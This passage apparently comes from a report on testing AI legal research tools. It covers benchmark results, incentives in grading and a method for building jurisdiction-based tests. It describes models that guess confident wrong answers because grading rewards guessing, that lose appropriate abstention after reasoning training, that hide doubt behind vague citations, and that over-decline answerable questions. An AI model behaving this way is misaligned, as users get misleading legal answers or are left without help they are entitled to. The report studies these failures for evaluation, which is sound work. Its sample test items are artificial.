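The corrections also make it harder to compare STARA with the commercial tools. Afane and colleagues rechecked all of STARA's apparent false positives, but for Westlaw AI and Lexis+ AI they rechecked only those on three topics. On those topics, 7 of STARA's 9 apparent false positives were correct, compared with 3 of 8 for Lexis+ AI and 5 of 47 for Westlaw AI. The commercial tools' overall scores still use the original answers.

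The 135 known corrections could not close the gap. Each one can turn a tool's error into a correct answer or the reverse, so they could raise Westlaw AI's accuracy by at most 8 percentage points, to about 66%. Lexis+ AI could reach about 68%, because it had only 97 apparent false positives that the corrections could turn into correct answers. Some of Westlaw AI's other yes answers might be right about rules that both STARA and the department missed, but the sample suggests few are. STARA's 92% is also provisional, because nobody systematically rechecked the questions on which STARA and the department both found no rule.

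The always-yes baseline in the last row of the table seems to use the corrected answers, while the commercial tools' scores use the original ones. The other rows imply that only about 42% of the original answers were yes, and the share reaches 50% only after the 135 corrections. This mismatch affects Afane and colleagues' conclusion that both commercial tools did worse on F1 than a tool that always answers yes. Against the original answers, always answering yes would give an F1 of about 0.59, slightly below Westlaw AI's 0.64. Always answering no would have been right 58% of the time, the same as Westlaw AI.

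### What the vendors replied to earlier tests

The dispute over these products began in 2024, when Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested AI research tools from the same two companies. Legal research services had claimed their products "avoid" hallucinations, according to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*. Thomson Reuters had refused access to its main Westlaw tool, so the first version of the study covered the company's Ask Practical Law AI instead. LexisNexis's *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* promoted the finding that its product had done better.

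Thomson Reuters then gave the researchers access. In the expanded study, Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the questions correctly and Westlaw's tool 42%, according to LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw's AI Hallucinates* (2024). Thomson Reuters replied that its internal testing showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). The company also invited customers to compare its products with others and proposed a consortium to develop shared tests.

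Both figures could be right if customers usually ask easier questions than the researchers did. The products have changed since 2024, and Thomson Reuters now has its own benchmark. In *When Legal AI Is Evaluated Like Legal Work, the Results Change*, Alexander (2026) describes a test in which experienced attorneys reviewed how the company's assistant handled 50 complex tasks. But Alexander works for Thomson Reuters, which also chose the tasks.

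### Questions that cross state lines

*VLAIR* (2025), a report by the AI testing company Vals AI, compared ChatGPT and three legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) with lawyers who did not use generative AI. Law firms supplied 200 questions, and lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, the quality of the sources for 40% and presentation for 10%. The four products scored between 74% and 78%, while the lawyers scored 69%.

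Average scores were 14 points lower on the fourteen questions that required the law of more than one jurisdiction. Every participant's score fell except ChatGPT's. One question required a survey of all 50 states. Counsel Stack ran out of time, and Alexi summarized a secondary source without looking up each state's law. ChatGPT and the lawyers answered correctly and completely but cited too few authoritative sources. Fourteen questions are too few to estimate the drop in scores precisely, and a single question shows little about how well a product handles surveys.

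Vals AI also made the test of local law easier by telling every participant which jurisdiction's law to search. It did this because some products have jurisdiction filters. The products therefore did not have to work out which law applied, the step that matters most for the Pennsylvania lawyer with a client injured in Maryland. One question named the wrong jurisdiction by accident. Three of the four products and the lawyers noticed and answered under the right law.

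The choice of products limits the results too. Vendors could withdraw before publication, so the published results could leave out products that did poorly. Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part. A third large provider, vLex, withdrew, saying that the test did not suit AI tools made for large organizations. At least one participant was also a Vals AI customer.

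### How well current models do

Legal Research Bench, also from Vals AI, uses a stricter standard. Practicing attorneys wrote each question with a list of everything a correct answer must contain, typically about nine items. An answer passes only if it includes every item and its links lead to the authorities it cites. An answer to the San Francisco deposit question that left out the interest would fail, though it would score well under partial credit.

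Under this kind of grading, a model can include most of the required items and still fail most questions. A model with an independent 91% chance of including each of nine items would include all nine about 43% of the time ($0.91^9 \approx 0.43$). Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85% of the available points but passed 43% of the questions. In about 41% of failures across all the models, the answer lacked at least one item of the highest weight, such as the central legal conclusion. In 4.3% of runs, the answer contained every required item but failed because of a bad link.

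Models have improved since that test. Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), a public ranking that uses 208 of the questions, gave these results on November 5:

| Model | Questions passed | Cost per question | Time per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 116 of 208 (55.8%) | $8.74 | 52 minutes |
| Muse Spark 1.3 Max | 115 of 208 (55.3%) | $0.59 | 5 minutes |
| Claude Opus 5 | 115 of 208 (55.3%) | $6.76 | 31 minutes |
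| Claude Fable 5.1 | 115 of 208 (55.3%) | $23.06 | 57 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 of 208 (43.8%) | $2.82 | 12 minutes |

The top model leads the next three by only one question, so the order at the top means little. The improvement of about 12 points over Claude Opus 4.8 is more substantial, but the best models still leave something out or get something wrong on nearly half the questions. Making more tool calls does not reliably help either. In the original test, Kimi K2.6 averaged 112 tool calls per question and passed 15.5% of the questions, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 29 calls.

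The AI model GPT-5.4 grades the answers. When Drozdov and colleagues compared its grades with those of three attorneys, it agreed with the majority on 87% of whole answers, about as often as the attorneys agreed with one another. Some grades will therefore be wrong, but grading errors are unlikely to account for a failure rate near 45%.

Results on other tests depend heavily on what the model has to do. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranks models on shorter legal reasoning tasks, and in October Claude Fable 5 led with 88.6%. The same model passed only 49.5% of the questions on Legal Research Bench, where it had to find the law as well as reason about it. Harvey, a legal AI company, has a test in which models carry out longer assignments using a client's documents. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports that the leading model fully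 passed only about a quarter of those assignments in October. Zhang, Esposito and Yang's employer publishes competing benchmarks, but the figure comes from Vals AI.

Two results from Legal Research Bench bear on local law. Models did worse on questions that required them to reconcile several authorities, for example by comparing jurisdictions or resolving conflicting decisions. The pass rate was 20.4% on these and 29.9% on the rest, and every model showed a gap. On questions about whether a rule was still good law, the pass rate was close to average, at 28.7%. Models in the Chinese study in the previous section usually applied the wrong version of a law, but they lacked the help that models had here, where questions often stated the date to which the answer should apply and the models could search.

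Family law had the lowest average score in the November ranking, 15.9%, compared with 48.8% for health law. This might be because divorce and custody depend mainly on state law, but immigration law, which is almost entirely federal, also averaged only 26.3%. The test had 22 family questions and 11 immigration questions, too few to determine whether state law is the cause.

People without a lawyer may also need to know where to get help nearby. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports on a November test of 23 models by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures. The models met between 30% and 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services, and did better at explaining the law.

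The November ranking gives results by area of law and type of reasoning but not by state. A lawyer in Virginia therefore can't tell whether a model that passes 55% of the questions overall does much worse on Virginia law, as the older models did in LaborBench. A model that says it has not found the answer also fails the question, just like one that confidently states the wrong rule.

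## Whether models decline or ask when they should

A test rewards guessing if it gives zero both for "I could not find the rule" and for a confident wrong deadline, because some guesses are right. Legal Research Bench scores answers this way, and so do most of the tests that AI companies use to compare models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes wrong answers partly to this kind of grading and partly to how models first learn facts.

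### Why models guess

Researchers from OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

No pattern connects people to their birthdays, so a model has to have seen a birthday in training to know it. Kalai and colleagues estimate how many such facts a model has missed with a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a birdwatcher logs 100 sightings, and 20 of them are of species seen only once. The chance that the next bird belongs to a species not yet on the list is then about 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no errors. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make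 no errors, so the result assumes that the model is well calibrated, as models at this stage usually are.

In simplified form, the floor is

$$\text{error rate} \gtrsim s - \frac{2}{m},$$

where *s* is the share of facts that appear once and *m* is the number of plausible wrong answers to each question. (The full result also subtracts terms for miscalibration and for the limited amount of training text.) A birthday has 364 wrong answers, so the subtraction hardly matters. A deposit deadline might have only nine, which would subtract 22 percentage points and leave no guaranteed floor when *s* is 20%. A section number can have hundreds. The theory therefore says more about citations than about deadlines, which fits the CrossLex results, where models chose the right answer far more often than they cited the right law. Deadlines also follow a pattern, so a guess will often be right except in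 states with unusual rules.

Companies then train the model further to act as an assistant, and could teach it to decline at this stage. But of the ten popular tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit. If a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or for declining, a model with a 10% chance of being right averages 0.1 points by guessing and nothing by declining. A company that trains its models to do well on such tests is training them to guess. Adding a search tool doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than declining when the search finds nothing.

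The proposed remedy is to penalize wrong answers and to state the penalty in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is the confidence that the examiner wants before the model answers. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the model's confidence exceeds the threshold.

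With *t* = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model that is 80% sure of Alabama's 60 days gains 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average by answering. One that is 70% sure loses 0.2 and should decline. (Kalai and colleagues give the penalty for this threshold as 2, but that is a slip. With a penalty of 2, answering would pay at any confidence above 67%.)

The rule is only as reliable as the model's confidence. With a threshold of 75%, a model will still answer if it is wrongly 95% sure that the client hurt in Maryland can recover $80,000.

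### Training for reasoning can make it worse

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that lacked a definite answer. Some left out a necessary fact, as when someone asks how much prednisone to give a dog prescribed 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't give its weight. Others rested on a false premise or had a similar defect. It counted a response as an abstention if the model admitted ignorance, asked for the missing fact, added a caveat or answered only part of the question.

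Larger models were hardly any better at abstaining when they should. Llama 3.1 did about equally well with 8 billion parameters and with 405 billion. The researchers also compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they came from and found that reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. It did so even on mathematics problems with necessary information deleted, although reasoning training targets mathematics. The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working through a problem but then gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training rewards confident, definite answers.

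A standing instruction that described when to abstain improved the results without causing many unnecessary abstentions, so a firm that sets up its own assistant should include one. However, all the models tested are now out of date, and the 24% figure comes from only two pairs. Varying the amount of reasoning in OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results.

### When the right authority is missing

In October 2026, Demir tested ten models, most of them current, on questions drawn from US court opinions. When a court cites a case, it often states the case's holding, meaning what that case decided, in parentheses. In the CaseHOLD test, a model must pick the hidden holding from five similar options. Demir added a sixth option, that none of the five is right. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, he replaced the correct holding with a similar one from another case, which made the sixth option correct.

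Six of the models were general language models. The other four were decision models, a type that the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026 with a model called Jev. A decision model returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. For example, it might give 55% to "none of these" and 30% to the most likely holding. A user can set how high the probability of "none of these" must be before the system declines.

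| Model | Chose a holding when none was right | Declined when one was right | Chose a wrong holding, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Decision models* | | | |
| Jev 1.14 | 30% | 26% | 18% |
| d1-ultra | 41% | 10% | 20% |
| pplx-decider | 57% | 2% | 26% |
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 61% | 10% | 35% |
| *General models* | | | |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 38% | 4% | 19% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 62% | 7% | 34% |
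| Mistral Small | 65% | 8% | 38% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 67% | 3% | 36% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 81% | 3% | 42% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86% | 2% | 48% |

The general models chose a holding in 38% to 86% of the questions where none was right. In one such question, a court had written that it should not create a new remedy just because that remedy looked fairer in hindsight. All six models picked a holding about claims and remedies that parties pursue too late.

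Jev was the most cautious model but hardly safer than Gemini overall, as shown in the last column (derived from Demir's other figures). It declined 26% of the questions that had a right answer, about six times Gemini's rate, but chose a wrong holding about as often as Gemini did. Jev did better than Gemini when the right holding was missing but worse when it was present. A buyer who looked only at how often a tool declines would miss this.

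A decision model's default threshold can also hide how useful its probabilities are. By default, pplx-decider recognized only 43% of the questions with no right holding, although its probabilities separated these from the other questions better than any other decision model's did. When Demir adjusted the threshold so that pplx-decider declined 4% of the answerable questions, the same share as Gemini, it recognized 58% of those with no right holding, close to Gemini's 62%.

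General models can also state a confidence if a user asks for one. In a pilot with 1,000 questions, GPT-6 Luna chose a holding for 60% of the questions that had no right answer, and its average stated confidence in these wrong choices was 91%. Declining to answer whenever the stated confidence fell below 90% reduced the errors considerably, but a user would need questions with known answers to find a threshold that works.

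### What caution costs

A wrong citation can end up in a court filing, while an unnecessary review costs a lawyer the time to look something up. Demir scores a system with

$$\text{cost} = k \times \text{wrong citations} + \text{unnecessary reviews}.$$

The ratio *k* is the number of unnecessary reviews that count as much as one wrong answer. It corresponds to the penalty that Kalai and colleagues propose. If declining a question that the model would have got right counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong answer as a loss of *k*, the model should answer when its confidence exceeds *k*/(*k* + 1). This threshold is 75% for *k* = 3, 83% for *k* = 5 and 91% for *k* = 10.

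Demir also tried accepting a general model's answer only when a decision model chose the same option, and sending the question to a person otherwise. For Gemini and pplx-decider, this cut wrong citations from 18.4% of questions to 9.4% and added about 1% to the price. Unnecessary reviews rose from 3.0% to 12.7%. The table gives the costs per 100 questions, and adds a system that declines everything for comparison:

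| System | Wrong citations | Unnecessary reviews | Cost at *k* = 1 | Cost at *k* = 5 | Cost at *k* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini alone | 18.4 | 3.0 | 21 | 95 | 187 |
| Gemini, if pplx-decider agrees | 9.4 | 12.7 | 22 | 60 | 107 |
| Decline every question | 0 | 69 | 69 | 69 | 69 |

Requiring agreement is worthwhile once a wrong citation counts for slightly more than one review. But at *k* = 10, where a wrong citation counts for as much as ten reviews, a lawyer would do better to look everything up than to rely on either version of the system. Demir likewise found that at this ratio, the best settings for most pairs of models sent over half the questions to a person. He knows of no measurement of *k* for legal research, so each firm has to choose its own value.

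The agreement rule also creates more work than the 12.7% figure indicates, because that figure excludes necessary reviews. Nearly a third of the questions had no right holding, and the system wrongly accepted a holding on at most 9.4% of all questions, so it must have correctly flagged at least another 22%. In total, more than a third of the questions ended without an accepted holding. In ordinary research, that share would depend on how often the right authority is missing, which nobody has measured.

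Demir tested mostly small, fast models, nearly all at their lowest reasoning setting. Stronger models may do better, although the AbstentionBench results are a reason not to assume so. He also tested only one way for authority to be missing. He did not test whether a model would reject a real case that was on point but came from the wrong jurisdiction or had since been overruled.

The agreement rule could easily fail in the Maryland example. It works when two models make different mistakes, but two models trained on similar text may both have learned the majority rule on shared fault and agree on $80,000. Checking whether one model gives the same answer repeatedly has the same weakness.

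### When the user leaves out a fact

If a tenant asks how long a landlord has to return a deposit but doesn't name a state, legal knowledge alone can't determine the answer. Kalai and colleagues set such questions aside because they judge an answer by the text of the question alone, and "21 days" can't be marked right or wrong unless the question names the state.

Omissions like this are probably common among people without lawyers. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) cites a survey in which federal chief judges and court clerks listed missing material information among the recurring problems in such people's filings. Tests of legal AI usually present facts that an expert has already selected and put in order. Lou and Shin conclude that high scores on these tests show only how well models serve lawyers.

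They also write that models silently fill in omitted facts 41.1% of the time, but the study they cite measured whether models meet requirements that their instructions leave out, not whether they invent missing facts. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) at Carnegie Mellon University studied the instructions that developers write for their products. They listed 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks, including travel advice, where one requirement was to remind travelers about visas. The researchers then gave models instructions that left out half the list. In 41.1% of cases, a model still met an unstated requirement more than 98% of the time.

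The findings still matter for an assistant that ought to ask where a tenant lives. Asking for the state is a requirement that applies only in some situations, because many questions don't depend on the state, and for requirements of this kind the share was 22.9%. When developers switched to a newer version of a model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. A firm whose assistant happens to ask for the state now should therefore add that requirement to the assistant's instructions and check after each update that it still asks. But the list of instructions shouldn't grow too long, because Yang and colleagues found that models followed each instruction less reliably as the number increased.

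Most of the legal tests described so far name the place or don't depend on it, so they can't show whether a model would ask about it. One of AbstentionBench's 20 question sets, the geographic part of a collection called SituatedQA, comes closer because its answers depend on the place. But these are general-knowledge questions, and a wrong answer is unlikely to cost the user money. *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* leaves out the country, but it examines which country a model assumes rather than whether it asks.

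### When the sources leave out a rule

In other cases the user has supplied every fact but the search has found only part of the law. *Beyond Case Law* (Chae, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,395 multiple-choice questions on South Korean fire-safety rules, each of which depends on two linked provisions. One question asks how to measure a floor's area when checking whether its openings exceed one-thirtieth of that area. The first provision contains the fraction, and the second, in a decree on buildings, defines floor area.

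The researchers gave the models only the first provision and offered "cannot be answered with the given information" as an option. Four open models chose it 43% to 54% of the time, and GPT-4o chose it 72% of the time. With both provisions, the same five models answered 79% to 86% of the questions correctly, so they could usually apply the law when they had all of it. Training had covered part of the material, and the models answered 56% to 67% of the questions correctly with no provisions at all, so some of their unsupported answers may have been right, but a user could not have told which.

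Chae and colleagues also trained two of the open models further on legal text. Both then did better when given the full law or none of it, but chose "cannot be answered" less often when a provision was missing. Legal training therefore doesn't guarantee that a product will notice a gap. The gap in the San Francisco example is harder to notice than those in the Korean examples, where the first provision refers to the second.

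### Vague answers in place of declining

A model can also give a vaguer answer when it is unsure. In *Knowing the Form, Not the Function*, Liao (2026) gave four models 118 civil-law questions from Taiwan's bar examination and asked them to explain their reasoning. The models usually cited articles of the code without being asked to. Liao then added an instruction that they could omit the article number when they were unsure of it.

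After the change, three of the models cited exact articles in about 5% of their responses, down from between 71% and 90%. But 85.7% of these models' new responses still invoked the law in general terms, such as "under the Civil Code". Their answers were no more accurate. GPT-4o-mini, for example, was right 37% of the time before the change and 38% after it. The fourth model, Qwen3.6-Flash, still cited articles in 57% of its responses, down from 96%.

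Leaving out a doubtful article number is more honest than inventing one, but it removes something the reader could have checked. "Under the relevant provisions, 21 days" sounds as sure as "under section 1950.5, 21 days" but gives a landlord nothing to look up. The exam format may have contributed, because it required the models to choose an answer even when they could not identify which law applied.

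### Training models to decline

Companies often train an assistant with a reward model, a second model that scores possible responses. If the reward model scores a fluent guess above an honest admission that the sources don't contain the answer, the assistant will learn to guess. Franzone, Noël and colleagues tried to correct this in *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (September 2026). They paired each of 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria with search results that either included or lacked the passage with the answer. Where the passage was missing, they marked declining as the better response.

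The best version of the model, based on the small open model Ministral-8B, picked the better of two responses 84.9% of the time, up from 59.3% before training. Guessing would have scored 50%. Responses that decline are usually shorter than answers, so a model can learn to judge responses by their length instead of by whether they are supported. Training on the original pairs, even with general examples added, raised the score by only 6.7 points. Rewriting the responses to similar lengths brought the gain to 25.6 points.

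The training also carried over to yes-or-no questions on US state housing statutes, where the score rose from 54.2% to 70.4%. The original model had chosen "yes" almost every time. Two larger models, though, gained less than 3 points each. These questions also test how well a model reads statutes more than whether it can decline. Franzone and colleagues did not use their reward models to train an assistant, so it is unknown whether an assistant trained this way would decline at the right times.

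Demir trained a question-answering model, the small open model Qwen3-8B, on 10,000 examples with correct answers. Before training, the model declined 58% of the questions that had a right answer, and afterward it declined only 7%. It also became much better at telling these questions from those with no right answer, but it chose a holding in 38% of the latter, up from 22%.

### Does caution make an assistant useless?

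An assistant that declined 58% of the questions it could have answered would be little help, and people would soon stop using it or switch to one that always answers. This is a good objection if declining is the only alternative to guessing. But for many questions of local law, the assistant could also ask for a fact or state the conditions under which its answer holds, and either would inconvenience the user less than declining would.

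Asking is worthwhile even when the assistant is nearly certain. Suppose a wrong answer is as bad as five unnecessary reviews, and having to reply to a short question is a tenth as bad as one. If the assistant is 95% sure that the tenant is in California, the expected harm of answering outright is 0.05 × 5 = 0.25 unnecessary reviews, against 0.1 for asking. Asking remains better until the assistant is 98% sure, whereas declining is better than answering outright only below 83%. The calculation assumes that the assistant will answer correctly once it knows the location. The tenth of a review is only an illustration, and asking five questions before every answer would burden the user much more.

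A conditional answer suits a question with only a few possible outcomes. A Washington tenant can read "30 days, or 14 if you rented a space for a mobile home" faster than they could answer a question about what they rented. If a tenant hasn't named a state, the assistant should ask, because a conditional answer would need 50 branches.

Neither approach helps when the assistant does not have the relevant law. The Pennsylvania lawyer has already said that the client fell in Maryland, so the assistant has nothing left to ask. If its search found no Maryland authority on shared fault, it should decline to say what the client can recover. It can still explain that Maryland law probably governs, that the client's share of the fault may decide the case, and that it found no Maryland source on the point. Unlike a bare refusal, this tells the lawyer what to look up.

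The tests described here don't show which of these responses serves users best. AbstentionBench counts questions, caveats and refusals all as abstention, and the models in Demir's test could only choose a holding or decline. An assistant might even do well under AbstentionBench's definition by ending every answer with "laws vary, so consult a lawyer", although general reminders of this kind did not help in *Cork v Smith*.

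A useful condition is specific, but an assistant that has no information about San Francisco's ordinance, for example, can't write "plus interest, if you live in San Francisco". It can still write that it searched California's statutes and did not check for city rules, so the tenant knows to look at the city's code.

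## How to build and score a test from differences between jurisdictions

None of the tests described so far shows whether a current assistant would give an Alabama tenant the right deadline, or would ask a tenant who hasn't named a state. A firm or legal aid office that wants to know can build its own test. Differences between states make this practical, because one question with many known answers shows whether an assistant has found the local rule or repeated the common one. The work goes in this order:

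1. Choose a question that jurisdictions answer differently.
2. Fix the date to which the answers apply and the sources that count.
3. Have a qualified person record the controlling text for each jurisdiction.
4. Write the test questions, or items.
5. Put each item to the assistant several times.
6. Grade the responses.
7. Investigate every response that disagrees with the answer key, because the key may be wrong.

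### From a legal question to an answer key

Test questions are better based on practical problems than on statutes. "How long can a landlord keep the deposit?" makes sense in every state, but a question about the Residential Landlord and Tenant Act works only where an Act has that name. Curran and colleagues took this approach from comparative law, where scholars call it functionalism. For CrossLex, Yang and colleagues chose 55 practical problems and wrote seven sets of facts for each, leaving out words that would reveal the legal system.

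An existing survey of state laws can supply the questions. *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark* (2025) started from a survey that asked which types of landlord each state's eviction law explicitly regulates. It split that question into yes-or-no items, such as one on residential landlords and another on landlords of floating homes. Such items are easy to grade, but an assistant that nearly always says yes can score well on them. Questions that ask for a number of days avoid this problem.

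The date matters because Washington's deposit deadline has been 14, 21 and 30 days at different times, and each is correct for some tenancy. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) recommends saving or identifying the version of each source in force on the chosen date. When the law changes, the old item remains valid for its date, and the builder adds a new item for the new date. The builder should also record what each assistant can search. If one assistant can see whether later courts have rejected a case and another is limited to free public text, the difference in their scores will mostly reflect the sources their subscriptions cover.

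For each state, a lawyer who practices there or a law librarian with access to the state's official code should record the controlling text, its section number, the date it took effect, its exceptions, and anything a city or county adds. A second person should then do the same without seeing the first record. Two legally trained reviewers checked every CrossLex item and went back to the official sources to settle disagreements.

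Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate that 250 questions take 125 to 250 hours of expert work, including linking claims in sample answers to their sources. Questions about deposit deadlines should take less time, since each answer is a number and a section of law.

Models should not choose the test items. If a builder keeps only questions on which several models agree, as CrossLex did, the test could lose many of the minority rules it is meant to cover.

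### Seven types of item

The deposit example can supply one item of each type:

| Type | Item | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Majority rule | A tenant left a rented house in Dallas on November 2, 2026, and gave the landlord a forwarding address in writing. How long does the landlord have to return the deposit? | 30 days, citing Texas Property Code § 92.103 |
| Minority rule | The same facts, but the house is in Birmingham, Alabama. | 60 days, citing Alabama Code § 35-9A-201 |
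| Recently changed rule | The same facts, but the house is in Seattle. | 30 days, citing RCW 59.18.280, and not the earlier 21 or 14 |
| No rule on the point | A tenant rents in a California city that has no ordinance on deposit interest. How much interest must the landlord pay? | None, because state law does not require it, with a note of the sources checked |
| Jurisdiction unstated | My lease ended and my landlord still has my deposit. How many days does the landlord have? | Ask where the home is and when the tenant left, and give no deadline yet |
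| False premise | California gives landlords 30 days to return a deposit. Mine sent it on day 25, so was that on time? | Correct the premise: the limit is 21 days, so the landlord was late |
| Controlling text removed | The Birmingham question again, after the tester has taken Alabama's deposit law out of the search collection. | State that the search found no Alabama source for the deadline, and suggest checking the Alabama Code |

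Thirty days is the most common deadline among the six states in the first section, so this example uses Texas to represent the majority. For a real test, the builder would have to count how many of all the states use each deadline.

The Dallas and Birmingham items differ only in the place. If an assistant answers "30 days" to both, the place has made no difference to its answer. Taranukhin and Shwartz recommend pairing every question with a version that changes one fact, such as the place, date or parties. The Seattle item could be paired with one in which the tenant left in March 2015, when the deadline was 14 days. An assistant that fails only the 2015 version is probably applying current law to everything, as models did with China's Civil Code. One that fails only the 2026 version is probably using an old text of the law.

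The answer key needs the most care when the correct answer is that a jurisdiction has no rule. That answer is only as reliable as the search behind it, and even the Labor Department's lawyers missed real provisions. The key should therefore list what its writer searched and when. A separate item can test unsettled law. For example, it could ask how long a Washington tenant had to sue over a deposit, as of a date before the state's Supreme Court decided *Silver*. A good response would explain that no controlling decision had yet settled which of the state's general time limits applied.

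To remove the controlling text, a tester also has to remove everything that repeats it. Franzone and colleagues removed the passage with the answer and all other passages under the same two-part section number. If the answer was in section 5.7.3, for example, they removed section 5.7.11 too. They then replaced the removed passages with ten others. For the Alabama item, the tester would also have to remove landlord guides, reprints and court decisions that mention the 60 days. A buyer usually can't edit a commercial product's collection, but can ask the product about something the vendor admits it does not cover, such as city ordinances.

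The assistant might still answer "60 days" from memory, which is correct but gives the user no source to check it against. The tester should decide before grading how to treat such answers, and counting them separately is safest. Chae and colleagues similarly report separate numbers for correct, wrong and declined answers.

### Asking more than once

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three models from 2024 the same 500 questions, 20 times each, at the setting that should vary the output least. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%. The questions were hard ones from federal appeals in which the judges had disagreed, so answers about a deposit deadline should vary less.

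A model's overall accuracy can stay nearly the same across repeated runs even when its answers to individual questions change. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) gave small models the same multiple-choice tests ten times. Each model's overall accuracy barely changed, but models with almost the same accuracy differed widely in how consistently they answered individual questions.

Five runs per item, each in a new conversation, would be a reasonable start. The tester should report the average share of wrong runs and list the items with mixed results. If an assistant gets the Birmingham item right in four runs out of five, roughly one in five Alabama tenants who ask it that question would get a wrong deadline.

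### Grading more than the number

The quickest way to grade a response is to compare its number of days with the key. Kuzma argues in *Jurisdiction-Sensitive Legal AI* that this loses too much information, because many different arguments lead to the same conclusion. A grader who checks only the number would mark "30 days" correct for Seattle whether the assistant found the current statute, applied Texas law, or gives that answer everywhere.

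Kuzma wants an assistant to produce a structured record of its argument, including its sources, how they rank, what would defeat the argument, and the dates on which the law was valid. A grader would use a rubric with fourteen criteria to check this record against the requirements of the particular legal system. If no argument meets those requirements, the assistant should say so. Kuzma has not yet shown that the proposal works as a measurement. He applies it only qualitatively, to documented failures and governance actions, so there are no scores to show whether two graders would agree or whether better records go with better answers.

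Taranukhin and Shwartz give more detailed instructions. They call a legal claim warranted if it meets the conditions listed in the first section, including that the cited authority applies in the jurisdiction and supports the claim. A grader splits the response into its consequential claims and links each one to a source. The grader then records one of seven outcomes: the source supports the claim directly; supports it by inference; supports it only in part; contradicts it; does not address it; does not apply; or the law is unsettled. If an assistant cites section 92.103 of the Texas code to the Birmingham tenant, the claim fails because the section does not apply in Birmingham, even though it contains the words "30 days".

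The grader also labels what the assistant did: answer, narrow the question, ask for a fact, warn, decline or correct a false premise. One response can get several labels. Some mistakes cancel the credit for good behavior. For example, an assistant that asks the tenant for a location but also states an unsupported deadline as settled law gets zero for behavior.

Errors also count by how much harm they could do. Each claim *c* gets a weight *w*(*c*), set in advance, and the score is

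$$\text{weighted error} = \frac{\text{total weight of unwarranted claims}}{\text{total weight of all claims in the response}}.$$

Suppose a response makes two correct background statements, each weighted 1, and gives a wrong deadline, weighted 5. One claim in three is wrong, but the weighted error is 5/7, or 71%.

This formula covers only claims the response makes. If an assistant tells the San Francisco tenant about the 21 days and leaves out the interest, its weighted error is zero. The omission appears only in a separate measure, claim recall, which is the share of the expected claims the response contains. Here recall would be one out of two, or 50%. A tester who uses the weighted error should always report recall with it.

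The evidence for this method is also limited so far. Taranukhin and Shwartz tried it on six questions with three answers each, all of which they wrote themselves, giving 42 pairs of claims and sources. Every source was real and on topic, but some did not support the claims. Because the researchers built this flaw into the answers, the trial shows that graders can tell the errors apart but not how often real assistants make them. Taranukhin and Shwartz acknowledge this and suggest testing several real systems on 20 to 50 questions. They add that the method would be less urgent if it rarely changed how systems are ranked or how their errors are diagnosed.

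*The AI Barrister Flight Simulator* (2026) would automate more of the checking. It combines a database of statutes, cases and the citations between them with a program that checks a model's answer for consistency. Some of its tasks are limited to one jurisdiction, and some depend on dates. But somebody would have to build the database for each jurisdiction and keep it current, which is the same kind of work as writing the answer key, but more of it.

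A deposit test probably only needs to record the number of days, the section cited, any local addition and what the assistant did. Grading claim by claim makes more sense for long answers, or where an error could cause someone to lose a home or a case.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose 40 of the 50 states share a rule, the other ten do not, and the test asks about each state once. An assistant that always gives the majority rule scores 80%. So does an assistant that is right 80% of the time in both groups:

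| | 40 majority states | 10 minority states | Overall | Average of the two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority rule | 40 right (100%) | 0 right (0%) | 80% | 50% |
| Equally good in both groups | 32 right (80%) | 8 right (80%) | 80% | 80% |

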